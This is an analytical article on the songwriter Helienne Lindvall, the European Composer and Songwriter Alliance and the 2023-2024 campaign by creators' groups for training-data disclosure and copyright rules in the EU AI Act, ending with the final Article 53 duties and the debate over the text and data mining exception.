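# Helienne Lindvall and the campaign for training-data transparency in the EU AI Act

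## Lindvall, ECSA and the draft law before the negotiations, to June 2023

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that place general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Organisations of authors, performers and musicians campaigned for such disclosure while the EU was negotiating the law in 2023. One of them was the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA), a Brussels-based federation of national associations of music authors. The Swedish songwriter and columnist Helienne Lindvall has been its president since 2022.

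Lindvall worked as a session singer, recording artist and performer in Stockholm and New York before settling in London, where she signed a publishing deal with BMG Scandinavia, according to ECSA's profile *Helienne Lindvall*. In its biography, also titled *Helienne Lindvall*, the American music college Berklee says she has worked with the artists Roger Sanchez and Big Daddy Wilson and with Jörgen Elofsson, who has written for Kelly Clarkson and Britney Spears. She wrote two music-industry columns for the Guardian, *Behind the Music* and *Plugged In*, and chaired the Ivor Novello Awards, the British prizes for songwriting and composing. She was also head of business and songwriter relations at Auddly, a platform for managing song data, including who wrote a song and who owns which share of it. ECSA's board chose her as president on 14 February 2022 (ECSA, 2022) and re-elected her in 2025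 for three more years.

Three European composers' federations, for popular, classical and film music, founded ECSA in 2007. By early 2023 it had 54 member organisations and represented over 30,000 professional composers and songwriters in 27 countries. The EU's culture programme, Creative Europe, co-finances it. ECSA set up a working group on technology and AI in 2022, and in March 2023 it joined the Human Artistry Campaign, which promotes uses of AI that support artists, according to ECSA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

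### How songs become training data

Developers need a very large body of material to train a generative model. Much of it comes from open datasets and from crawling and scraping the web, and it typically includes copyright works, according to *Training data in, court case out?* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Lyrics appear on many web pages, and recordings on video and streaming sites, so a wide enough crawl will pick up both. Software converts the words or sound into numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal values until its predictions fit the material. According to Fondia's *Amendments to the AI Act addressing copyright issue*, the model retains mostly patterns and structures, from which it can generate new texts, images or songs with similar characteristics. But the developer has usually had to copy the works to train the model, and Quintais (2025),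 in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, identifies this copying as the point where copyright law becomes relevant.

A finished model gives an author little evidence of whether it was trained on their work, because it contains no folder of songs to search. Large models may memorise works and produce close copies when prompted in the right way, according to *Infringing AI*, a journal article on liability for AI output. In spring 2023 such copies seemed rare. Artists suing the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion conceded in their complaint that no output was likely to be a close match for any specific training image, according to *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a legal analysis published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog at the time. Failing to extract a copy therefore doesn't show whether a work was used, and a song in a familiar style proves little, because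 the model could have learnt the style from other people's songs. The remaining evidence is in the developer's own records, and OpenAI was already facing criticism for refusing to share details of its dataset, according to Coulter and Mukherjee in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters report from spring 2023.

### The text and data mining exception and the opt-out

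Copying a protected work normally requires permission from the rightsholder, who may be the author or a company such as a publisher or label. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions doing scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. For works online, rightsholders can opt out by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions.

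It is still disputed whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models at all. Google has relied on it before a Hungarian court, which stayed the case in April 2025 to put questions to the EU Court of Justice (Bonadio, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*). In an interview, Lindvall welcomed a draft European Parliament report that took the view that Article 4 does not cover such training (Polydorou, 2025, *Helienne Lindvall*).

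If the exception does apply, the opt-out is the author's main protection. Kluwer Copyright Blog describes a disagreement among commentators in 2023 about how much it was worth. Paul Keller thought opt-outs could strengthen rightsholders' bargaining position and lead to paid licences. Trendacosta and Doctorow expected large companies to use their market power to make artists sign away their "training rights" cheaply. Their worry has some force in music, where songwriters commonly assign rights to publishers.

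The opt-out also depends on knowing what is in the datasets. By late April 2023, according to the company Spawning, artists had used its tools to remove more than a billion artworks from the training set for an upcoming version of Stable Diffusion, which was possible because the dataset was open to inspection. If a company keeps its dataset private, an author can post a reservation but cannot see whether the developer respected it or copied the work before the reservation was posted. For this reason Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain and generally favoured the opt-out model, wanted a "robust general transparency requirement" for developers of generative AI.

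Songs make the opt-out harder to exercise as well as to check. A pop song may have four or five writers, each with a different publisher, and the recording carries separate rights that often belong to a label. Article 4 has no rule for when one co-owner reserves the right and another does not. A machine-readable reservation also has to be placed where the crawler will find the work, and songwriters seldom control the lyrics sites and streaming services that carry their songs. As with other copyright works, ownership differs from country to country, nobody has to register a work, and ownership data is generally poor. Lindvall's former employer, Auddly, built its business around such data.

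### The Commission's and the Council's drafts

An EU law of this type starts with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each settle their own version. In Parliament, members called rapporteurs lead the drafting, and members vote on the text in committee and then in plenary. Negotiators from all three institutions next meet in private, in talks called trilogues, to agree a single text, which Parliament and the Council must both formally approve. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament settled its own in June 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*).

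The Commission wrote its proposal a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The word "chatbot" occurs once in its 108 pages, and the references to AI-generated content are largely about deepfakes. The proposal did not require developers to disclose copyrighted training material. Its nearest provision, Article 52(3), covered output and required anyone using an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content was artificial.

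The Council's position of December 2022 narrowed this labelling duty by exempting content that forms part of an "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work or programme", subject to safeguards for the rights of third parties. This exception directly provoked organisations of authors and performers, whose members make such works.

### The joint statement of 9 February 2023

ECSA responded jointly with five other federations, which represent writers and literary translators, screen directors, actors, musicians and screenwriters. Their statement, *True culture needs originals* (ECSA, 2023), names no individual, so it is evidence of the six organisations' shared position, not of Lindvall's personal views.

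It opens with the federations' complaint that AI applications increasingly use works and performances to "feed" and train themselves without the consent or knowledge of the people who made them, in breach of those people's rights. The federations did not mention the text and data mining exception, although it is the obvious legal defence for this copying. They also described AI as a technology "whose principle consists solely of copying and mixing", which is a poor description of a model that learns statistical patterns.

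Most of the specific demands concern Article 52. The federations wrote that they "strongly object" to the Council's exception, called its wording "ambiguous and pernicious", and saw no compelling need for secrecy about the use of AI in creative work. But they made the duty in the Commission's text sound broader than it was. They quoted it as applying to users of any system that "generates or manipulates image, audio or video content", and left out the limit that follows. The Commission's wording, which European Parliament (2022) reprinted beside the Legal Affairs Committee's amendments, covered only content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear to be authentic, so an AI-made song that imitated nobody would have needed no label. The Commission's text also had an artistic exception, for uses "necessary for the exercise of the right to freedom of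 expression" and of the arts. The Council's exception was looser because a work only had to be evidently creative, and nobody had to show that leaving off the label was necessary.

The Legal Affairs Committee had proposed amendments that fell in between. A creative work would still have to disclose any deepfake material, in a way "that does not hamper the display of the work", and the applicable copyrights where relevant. But the committee also limited the definition of a deepfake to depictions, made without consent, of people appearing to say or do things they had not. The six federations asked it to clarify the text so that the rule would cover all deepfakes and any use of one in a creative work would require the consent of the person it resembled or otherwise concerned.

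Beyond Article 52, the federations made two general requests. They asked for consent, both for using authors' and performers' work through AI and for using AI in their own creative process. They also asked for "maximum transparency" whenever anyone uses AI to make creative works, from development to release. A generous reading of that phrase could include training data, but the federations proposed no mechanism for it and did not ask developers to publish a summary of what they had trained on.

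### Parliament's position of 14 June 2023

Parliament was not planning such a summary in February either. Dragoş Tudorache, one of its two lead rapporteurs on the Act, told Reuters that month that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. Four anonymous sources who had been at the meetings told Coulter and Mukherjee that on 17 April 2023 Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. The proposal won support across the parties.

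The date may be slightly late, because a Parliament draft with 14 April in its file name, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), already required providers of generative models to "document and disclose the use of training data protected under copyright law". The rapporteurs may have circulated the text before presenting it at the meeting three days later. Either way, the idea was in Parliament's draft by mid-April, and Reuters credits the two rapporteurs with it.

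According to the same account, Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, made a proposal much closer to what the six federations had wanted. It would have forced companies to ask rightsholders for permission before using their data. His colleagues rejected it as too restrictive and a threat to the emerging industry. Parliament therefore rejected consent, one of the two general demands in the February statement, at the same time as it approved a form of the other, transparency.

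Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that members reached a political deal on the whole text on 27 April. A compromise version that leaked around then referred to making publicly available "a summary" of the use of copyrighted training data. The phrase had become "a sufficiently detailed summary" by the time Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* described the amendments, before the plenary vote.

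The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The new Article 28b(4)(c) in its text required providers of foundation models used in generative AI to "document and make publicly available a sufficiently detailed summary" of "the use of ...". "Foundation model" was Parliament's term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The clause applied without prejudice to copyright legislation, so it left open whether the training itself was lawful.

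The draft law's phrase "sufficiently detailed" also left open how much detail was enough, who would judge that and for what purpose. In a post on the leaked version, Kluwer Copyright Blog had warned that nobody could comply with the duty if it meant an itemised list of works and their owners, because the threshold for protection is low, works need no registration and ownership data is bad. The same problems make opt-outs difficult. Parliament had added the duty at the last minute, without an impact assessment. The post suggested aiming for access to datasets, so that rightsholders could exercise their opt-outs, or for a duty of best efforts.

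Pressure from creators was plausibly part of the background to the clause in Article 28b, alongside the sudden success of ChatGPT, but there is no known link between ECSA's February statement and the clause's wording. Kluwer Copyright Blog presents Parliament's move as a response to growing calls for transparency, including Communia's recommendation and a separate appeal by authors and performers, but does not mention the February statement. The Reuters account does not credit any creators' organisation.

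The first trilogue began on the evening of the vote, according to Agence Europe. ECSA and its partners issued statements about the negotiations in September and November 2023, when the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" had already been in Parliament's text for months.

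## The campaign during the negotiations, July to December 2023

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, but its disclosure clause still had to be agreed in the trilogues. Over the next six months, ECSA joined in four public texts on AI. Three were statements on the draft Act by the creators' coalition, which had grown from six federations in February to 13 organisations of authors, performers and other creative workers. The fourth was an open letter to governments around the world.

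### The July statement and open letter

The coalition sent its July statement to policymakers on the 17th, and ECSA very probably signed it. ECSA's *Activity report 2023* counts it as the second in the series of joint statements that began in February, with 13 endorsing organisations, although the report's timeline omits it.

According to ECSA, the coalition now wanted the highest level of transparency about the copyrighted works developers used for training and about AI output. It made this explicit demand a month after Parliament voted for a disclosure duty.

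The coalition also asked policymakers to clarify the text and data mining exception, and argued that AI developers were wrongly relying on it. Hasbrouck (2023), in *Authors’, Performers’ And Other Creative Workers’ Organisations Joint Statement On Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the legal argument, which is based on the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties and the Copyright Directive. The test allows an exception only in certain special cases, and only if it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The coalition held that current practice did not meet these conditions.

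One of its members, the European Writers' Council (2023), gave a fuller explanation later that month. It said that developers were copying works to make products that compete with and replace those works, and that national laws gave authors no compensation for the copying. The argument fits the second and third conditions well if generated books and songs take sales from human-made ones, but the Council gave no figures on that.

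The coalition added that authors and performers could not use the opt-out effectively, because they could not see which works developers were using and had trouble finding out how to opt out. The Council went further, claiming that nobody was applying machine-readable opt-outs anywhere. This was an exaggeration, since visual artists had already used Spawning's tools to withdraw images. However, the Council's own example was the book trade, where it knew of no working opt-out notices.

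ECSA co-signed the open letter of 20 July with collecting societies, independent music publishers and other creators' groups. CISAC's *Global Creators and Performers Demand Creative Rights in AI Proliferation* (2023) sets out the signatories' seven principles for governments. They wanted AI companies to keep records and to disclose their use of works in enough detail "to allow traceability and licensing", which is a more practical standard than "maximum transparency". They were less clear about exceptions, objecting in the heading only to those without an effective opt-out, but in the text below it to any that let AI systems exploit works without authorisation or payment.

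### The September statement

The coalition addressed the Act again on 26 September. ECSA is one of the 13 signatories of the European Federation of Journalists' *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* (2023), alongside federations of journalists and voice actors.

The signatories' central argument was that creators had legal rights they could not use. Besides copyright, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gave them rights over their personal data, which can include a recorded voice or a face. But a songwriter or actor who doesn't know that a developer has used their work or voice cannot object or negotiate a fee. In ECSA's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft EU AI Act*, the coalition concluded that neither law's protections had "a slightest chance to work" unless developers of generative AI faced strict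 transparency requirements.

This is more convincing for copyright than for data protection. The GDPR already entitles people to ask a company whether it is processing data about them, though it is difficult to get companies to comply. EU copyright law has no general equivalent, so an author who suspects a developer of using their work may have to start a lawsuit with little evidence.

The coalition welcomed Parliament's clause but asked negotiators to extend it to the reproduction of "any protected works and any personal data" for training. Including protected works seems to add little, because Parliament's text already covered training data protected under copyright law. It may have been meant to cover performances, which are protected by separate rights related to copyright. Adding personal data would have made a larger difference, for example to voice actors, who often own no copyright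 in a script or recording and would have learnt little from a summary that covered only copyrighted works.

The coalition also wanted creators to have accessible means of giving or withholding authorisation when developers used their work or planned to use it. A public summary could not provide this, because it describes training that has already happened. At best, an author could use it to complain or ask for payment. Parliament's members had rejected a permission requirement in the spring, but the coalition was still asking for one alongside the disclosure duty.

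The organisations softened their February position on labelling slightly. They accepted that a label could be adapted to the type of content so that it did not hinder the work's exploitation. But they rejected both the exception for freedom of expression and the arts and the Council's exception for "evidently creative" works.

### Two other positions on disclosure

Publishers, record labels, film producers and collecting societies made a more specific demand in a joint letter during the trilogues. GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems* lists 12 signatories, including GESAC (a group of authors' collecting societies), the record-label federations IFPI and IMPALA, and two music publishers' associations. ECSA is not among them.

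These organisations wanted developers and deployers to keep detailed records, going back to the start of development, of the works they used and the basis on which they had accessed them. Rightsholders would be able to see the records, and if a company failed to keep them, the law would presume that it had used the works. The duty would cover any system that was available in the EU or whose output was used there. The signatories wanted this scope in order to prevent "AI laundering", in which a company trains a model in a country with weaker rules and then offers it in Europe.

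In their letter, they described Parliament's clause as already requiring enough detail for rightsholders to identify and enforce their rights. Parliament had left that open, so they were giving the clause the meaning they wanted.

Their letter and the coalition's September statement also differ on who gives permission. The companies and collecting societies wrote of licences from the "relevant right holders", while the coalition wanted authors and performers themselves to decide. If a songwriter has assigned rights to a publisher, the publisher could validly license a song for training without the songwriter's agreement.

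Creative Commons, which publishes widely used free copyright licences, and Communia took a different view. They published their position with other civil society groups on 23 October, the day before a trilogue. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) supported more transparency about all training data, copyrighted or not. It also defended the text and data mining exceptions as a suitable framework for AI training that strikes "the right balance" between rightsholders and users.

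They wanted lighter duties for non-commercial developers, small companies and open-source models. They argued that if the burden were too heavy, only a few large companies could afford to develop AI. They also opposed making developers list every item in their training data, which they considered impractical and unnecessary for checking opt-outs.

Communia considered the "sufficiently detailed summary" so vague that it would create legal uncertainty for everyone, and proposed an alternative. Developers would publish a list of the websites and other sources of their training data, and a list of the machine-readable opt-out methods they had respected. An author could then check whether the developer had used a lawful source and whether it recognised the author's opt-out method.

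Communia's list would work well for a novelist whose texts appear on one personal website, but less well for a songwriter. A lyrics site on the list would suggest that the developer had copied the song's words, but a large video platform would give little indication of whether a particular recording was in the dataset. The list would still have exposed pirate sites, a major grievance at the time. According to Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023), European federations of writers, publishers and booksellers complained on 19 October that developers had illegally used millions of books. Article 4 covers only works to which the developer has lawful access, so evidence of a pirate source could undermine a developer's defence even if the author had never opted out.

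### Self-regulation and the technology industry's objections

By November the creators' groups had a more basic worry, that the Act might contain no binding rules for foundation models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in which they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. According to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), there would be no sanctions at first, though governments could introduce them later if developers broke the code.

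The three governments argued that the risks of AI come from its applications, not the technology. On this view, if a model that can write song lyrics is also used to help screen job applicants, the law should regulate the screening. They also opposed "un-tested norms" for a technology that was changing quickly. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play "in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, said the paper balanced opportunities and risks in an area that was still legally and technically undefined.

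None of the reported arguments for the paper concerned copyright. The disclosure duty was at risk mainly because Parliament had put it in Article 28b, among the rules for foundation models. If negotiators replaced those rules with a code of conduct, the duty could be dropped too. The model cards would not necessarily replace it, because their reported contents included capabilities, intended uses and the results of bias studies, but not the works used in training.

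Parliament wanted to keep the rules in the law. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had said on 15 November that leaving foundation models to later measures might break the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario". The next trilogue was on 6 December. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, had only until the end of the year to finish the Act. Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’* described the trilogue as possibly the last chance for a deal under Spain's presidency.

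Björn Ulvaeus, the ABBA member and president of CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, appealed to the governments contesting the transparency duties. In his *Statement on the EU AI Regulation*, he argued that countries with the "strongest and proudest cultural traditions" had the most to gain from protecting their songwriters and artists. The statement names no country, but he presumably meant the description to flatter France and Italy.

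Technology companies had been lobbying against new duties since the summer. In July, EARE, an alliance of companies and researchers, called for legal clarity instead of "another copyright reform" in *Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On 23 November, the day of the coalition's next statement, 33 representatives of the digital industry issued their own, published by DIGITALEUROPE as *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). It puts the share of European companies using AI at 8%, against an EU target of 75%. The signatories warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI-enabled product into compliance with the Act.

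That figure was for the Act's product rules and does not measure the cost of summarising training data. The signatories supported limiting the rules for foundation models to "transparency standards", which could have included a summary. But they thought copyright needed no new provision, because rightsholders could already opt out under Article 4.

Six technology associations developed the point four days later in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They said copyright duties did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and objected that nobody had assessed the duties' impact or consulted those affected. The objection about the missing impact assessment was fair. Their claim that the existing opt-out could deal with the problem was weaker, because they did not explain how an author could find out whether a developer had respected it.

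### The November statement

The coalition responded to this pressure with a statement on 23 November. In the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023), the same 13 organisations, including ECSA, wrote that they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace meaningful obligations with "light touch self-regulation". They supported the efforts of Parliament and the Spanish presidency, and made five demands.

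The coalition wanted the "highest level of transparency" about the datasets that developers use for generative AI. This was less specific than the rightsholders' letter or Communia's proposal. The coalition did not say whether developers should publish a list of works, a list of sources or a summary, or whether creators should have access to more information than the public.

They also wanted "strong record-keeping" about the use of copyright-protected content. Even unpublished records matter, because a court or regulator can ask for them later. Without a duty to keep them, a developer might be unable to say what it had used, even under a court order.

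A more ambitious demand was that deployers prove that the training of their AI had complied with EU and national law, including copyright and data-protection law. This would have reversed the usual burden of proof, under which the author has to show that someone copied the work. The coalition probably meant developers, whom it had named in September, rather than deployers. In the Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a game studio that generates background music with a tool it has bought. The studio would seldom have a record of how the developer trained the model.

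The labelling demand was almost the same as before. Deployers should tell the public, visibly or audibly, when AI had generated or altered what they were watching, hearing or reading, with no broad exceptions.

Finally, the coalition did not want the Act to mention Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. The Spanish presidency had proposed that providers of foundation models should demonstrate adequate measures to comply with the article's opt-out. The coalition argued that the Act had to "withstand the test of time", so it should not name mechanisms that had yet to prove their "legitimacy and effectiveness".

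The word "legitimacy" suggests another reason. The coalition had argued in July that developers did not meet the conditions for using the exception. If the Act required developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, they could argue that EU lawmakers had accepted Article 4 as the rule for AI training, and that any work could be used unless its owner had opted out. Authors would then have lost the argument for prior consent in a law meant to be about transparency.

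There was a reasonable argument against the coalition's position. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, a duty to demonstrate compliance with the opt-out would "significantly strengthen" creators' ability to prevent or license the use of their works. If courts decide that Article 4 covers generative AI, authors would be better off with a regulator checking that developers respect their opt-outs. The coalition was in effect giving up some help with the opt-out to keep its claim that developers needed permission in the first place.

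That made more sense for songwriters than for authors who control their own websites. In *Europe at the Crossroads*, Lindvall (2026) later called opting out "practically impossible" for a songwriter like her. She also complained that AI companies had scraped musical works before their authors had a fair chance to opt out, which no later compliance check would undo.

### Lindvall's own remarks

The day after the coalition's statement, Lindvall told the music-industry news service Complete Music Update that it was crucial for developers not to use works by authors and artists as training data "without their knowledge and consent", so "we need mandatory transparency requirements, without broad exception loopholes". She warned that all creators' livelihoods were in jeopardy without a balanced Act. She also said that AI should help society progress, and that it would "lose its purpose" without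 a "human-centric approach to creation" (CMU's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023)).

With "mandatory", Lindvall was clearly responding to the three governments' proposal. It is less clear which loopholes she meant. The coalition had written of "broad exceptions" when discussing labelling, but her remark directly followed a point about training data. She also made consent central, while the November statement criticised the lack of consent but did not call for a new consent rule. Mandatory transparency would give creators the knowledge she spoke of, but whether their consent is required depends on copyright law.

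In the article, Helen Smith, the head of IMPALA, supported the same duties for a more commercial reason. She told CMU that independent labels were interested in licensing music to AI companies, and that transparency and record-keeping were vital to negotiating those licences.

Little else that Lindvall said about the Act in these months is on record. She took part in two panels on AI and deepfakes at the MaMA music convention in Paris in October. One, on 12 October, was about whether AI was a desirable future for music, but CISAC (2023) reported the views of its own director general, Gadi Oron, and mentioned only that Lindvall also spoke. ECSA lists no meeting between her and the Act's negotiators from July to December. Its secretary general, Marc du Moulin, spoke on a panel about AI and music rights in Zurich in September. The alliance's case to the negotiators is therefore known mainly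 from the joint statements, which do not show what Lindvall contributed.

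## What the final text required and how the creators' groups responded, December 2023 to 2024

The trilogue opened on 6 December 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in the night of 8–9 December. They kept binding rules for general-purpose AI models, including a duty to summarise training content, although France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead. Codes have a smaller role in the Act, where a provider may follow a code of practice to show that it is meeting its legal duties.

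### From the deal to the law

The member states' ambassadors still had to approve the text. On 1 February 2024, the day before they met, a coalition of "over two hundred organisations" from the creative sectors urged them to do so. The signatories called the new duties "light-touch obligations" and a "minimum basis" for ensuring that developers sought permission. Their letter appears in full in IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024). In November, ECSA's coalition had attacked "light touch self-regulation", but the February signatories used almost the same phrase to reassure governments that worried about overregulation.

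ECSA probably did not sign this letter. CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Statement* (2024) lists 106 signatories, and neither ECSA nor any other member of the creators' coalition is among them. The list is incomplete, since it omits EANA (2024), an alliance of news agencies that announced it had co-signed the letter. But ECSA does not mention the letter in its newsletter for that month or among the AI statements in its activity report. Most of the organisations on the list represent publishers, record labels, producers or collecting societies. ECSA had not signed that group's letter during the trilogues.

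The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February, after what ECSA (2024) called "weeks of intense negotiations". The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2024) called the vote an important step but complained that many of the new rules "remain unclear". Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it in May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025.

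### The copyright policy and the training-content summary

Article 53 contains the two duties that matter most to creators, and the EU's 2026 amendments left both unchanged. Its wording is in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular to "identify and comply with" opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including by using state-of-the-art technologies. A developer therefore has to recognise an opt-out when it collects material, and then either leave the work out or get a licence. In SAA's *EU AI ACT Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), publishers, labels and collecting societies welcomed the Act's reach because they understood the duties to apply wherever a company had trained its model. They had asked for this during the trilogues to prevent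 "AI laundering". Lawmakers put this rule in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves.

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" the model. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The duty covers all training content, including books whose copyright has expired, recorded performances and personal data, whereas Parliament's draft had covered only training data protected under copyright law.

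This change spared developers from working out which items in a very large dataset were still in copyright. The final text also came closer to the position of Creative Commons and Communia, which had wanted more transparency about all training data. The disadvantage for rightsholders is that providers do not have to separate protected works from free material, so a songwriter might learn that a dataset contains music without learning how much of it was in copyright.

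Some supporters made the duty sound stricter than it is. In its newsletter on Parliament's vote, ECSA (2024) described a summary "of the works used to train their models", and the rightsholders' statement of the same month had almost identical wording. The law refers to "content" and does not require an account of individual works.

*Recital 107*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, states that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers could, for example, list the main training datasets, such as large databases or archives, and describe their other sources in prose. This would help a songwriter if a developer had trained on a well-known music dataset with a searchable index. But a developer that had collected recordings from thousands of websites could satisfy the recital with a paragraph about "publicly available audio", from which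 the songwriter would learn almost nothing.

Under the recital, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to "exercise and enforce their rights". Creators can therefore argue that a summary too vague for this purpose is not sufficiently detailed. But the recital also requires "due account" to be taken of trade secrets and confidential business information, and developers can argue that their choice and mix of sources fall into this category. The lawmakers left the AI Office to decide in its template how to balance these interests.

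The final text also limited what the AI Office would check. Under Recital 108, the office monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, without a "work-by-work assessment of the training data". A songwriter who suspects that a developer copied a particular song still has to go to court.

Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to prepare more detailed technical documentation of the model, including its training process, and provide it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The authorities must keep it confidential, so rightsholders have no access. Developers of most open-source models do not have to prepare this documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary.

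### The 2023 demands compared with the text

| What the coalition asked for in 2023 | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules instead of self-regulation | Legal duties for providers, with codes of practice as a way to show compliance | Granted |
| Disclosure covering all protected works and personal data | A summary of all training content | Granted |
| The "highest level of transparency" about datasets | A public summary that can be limited to the main datasets and a description of other sources | Partly granted |
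| Strong record-keeping about copyright-protected content | Confidential technical documentation for the authorities | Partly granted |
| Labels on AI-generated content, without broad exceptions | Labels on deepfakes, with a lighter duty for evidently creative works | Partly granted |
| Proof that training complied with the law | A policy for complying with copyright law | Refused |
| Means for creators to give or withhold authorisation | No new right of consent | Refused |
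| No mention of Article 4 of the Copyright Directive | Article 53(1)(c) names Article 4(3) | Refused |

The coalition did better on transparency than on consent. Its influence on this result is hard to judge, because Parliament's draft already included a public summary when the coalition asked for one. In September 2023 the coalition asked for a wider duty that included personal data, and the final duty is wider. But no known source connects the change to that request, and Creative Commons and Communia had also called for broader disclosure.

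The labelling rule was a compromise. The Council had wanted to exempt "evidently creative" works. Under the final text, the makers of such works must still disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

The last refusal had the largest legal consequences, because it lets developers argue that the EU has accepted the text and data mining exception as the rule for AI training.

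### Whether the exception covers generative AI

The same 13 organisations responded to the adopted text on 25 April 2024 in ECSA's *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act*. They welcomed the law as "a first step in the right direction" and thanked Parliament for championing the copyright and transparency rules. But they thought even a well-implemented Act would be only "a temporary fix for a much larger problem" unless lawmakers also secured consent and payment for creators.

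Most of the statement is about the exception. The coalition argued that the Act refers to Article 4 but "does not effectively extend the scope of this exception". Whether the exception covers generative AI therefore depends on the Copyright Directive itself, which does not mention AI. The coalition added that courts should interpret copyright exceptions narrowly, and that the EU Court of Justice had not yet decided the question. This was true at the time, as the Hungarian court's questions about Google came a year later.

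The coalition had some political support for its view of what lawmakers had intended in 2019. At a meeting of creative sector representatives and AI companies that Axel Voss convened on 15 April, he and several speakers said that the exception "was not conceived with generative AI in mind", according to ECSA (2024). Voss was well placed to know, because he had led Parliament's work on the Directive. But he had also tried in 2023 to make developers ask for permission, and a court would give little weight to one politician's recollection five years later.

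The coalition's main legal argument was again the three-step test, which it had raised in July 2023. A copyright exception must pass every step. First, it must be confined to special cases, so its scope has to be limited and clear. Second, it must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, which roughly means that the exempt copying may not undercut the ways rightsholders usually earn money. The third step forbids only unreasonable harm to rightsholders' interests, and a safeguard such as payment can make a larger harm reasonable.

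A developer might copy a composer's recordings from the web, train a model on them and sell background music to film studios. The coalition's objections fit the steps, although it did not go through them one by one. It described the copying as "systematic and extensive", which does not suggest a special case. It said that the output closely resembles creators' work and directly competes with it, as would happen if a studio bought generated music instead of commissioning the composer. In this example, the composer also receives nothing for the copies.

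The developer's best reply is that composers can opt out. If they can withdraw their work whenever they object, the exception doesn't take away their control, and any harm is easier to justify. The coalition's complaints about opt-outs therefore matter legally as well as practically. In its view, developers had scraped creators' works and personal data without giving them a chance to reserve their rights. If a court agrees, the exception lacks the safeguard that should make it reasonable.

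The point about competition is more open to dispute. Copyright protects a composer's music from copying but does not protect a general style. A developer could argue that a new piece that copies no melody or recording is lawful competition, even if the composer loses work. The coalition could answer that the exempt copying happened earlier, in training, and made that competition possible.

Those who think the exception applies can point to the Act's wording. Recital 105 states that developers may use text and data mining "extensively" to retrieve and analyse training content. It then describes the Directive's exceptions and concludes that providers need permission to mine a work if its rightsholder has opted out, which naturally implies that they do not need it otherwise. Article 53(1)(c) supports this reading, because there would be little reason to make providers look for opt-outs if they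 needed permission for every work.

The Directive's definition of text and data mining also helps them, because training a model consists largely of finding patterns. On this view, the Directive didn't need to mention AI, because lawmakers chose a definition broad enough to cover later techniques.

One reasonable answer is that collecting and analysing works could fall under the exception while some later copying in training does not, in which case the duty to respect opt-outs would still have a purpose. Another is that a recital in a law on AI cannot change a copyright directive. The European Copyright Society (ECS, 2025), a group of legal scholars, noted in an opinion that the duties for general-purpose models entered the Act "in its final stage of negotiation". That was a poor time to settle the scope of a copyright exception, and the lawmakers did not amend the Directive.

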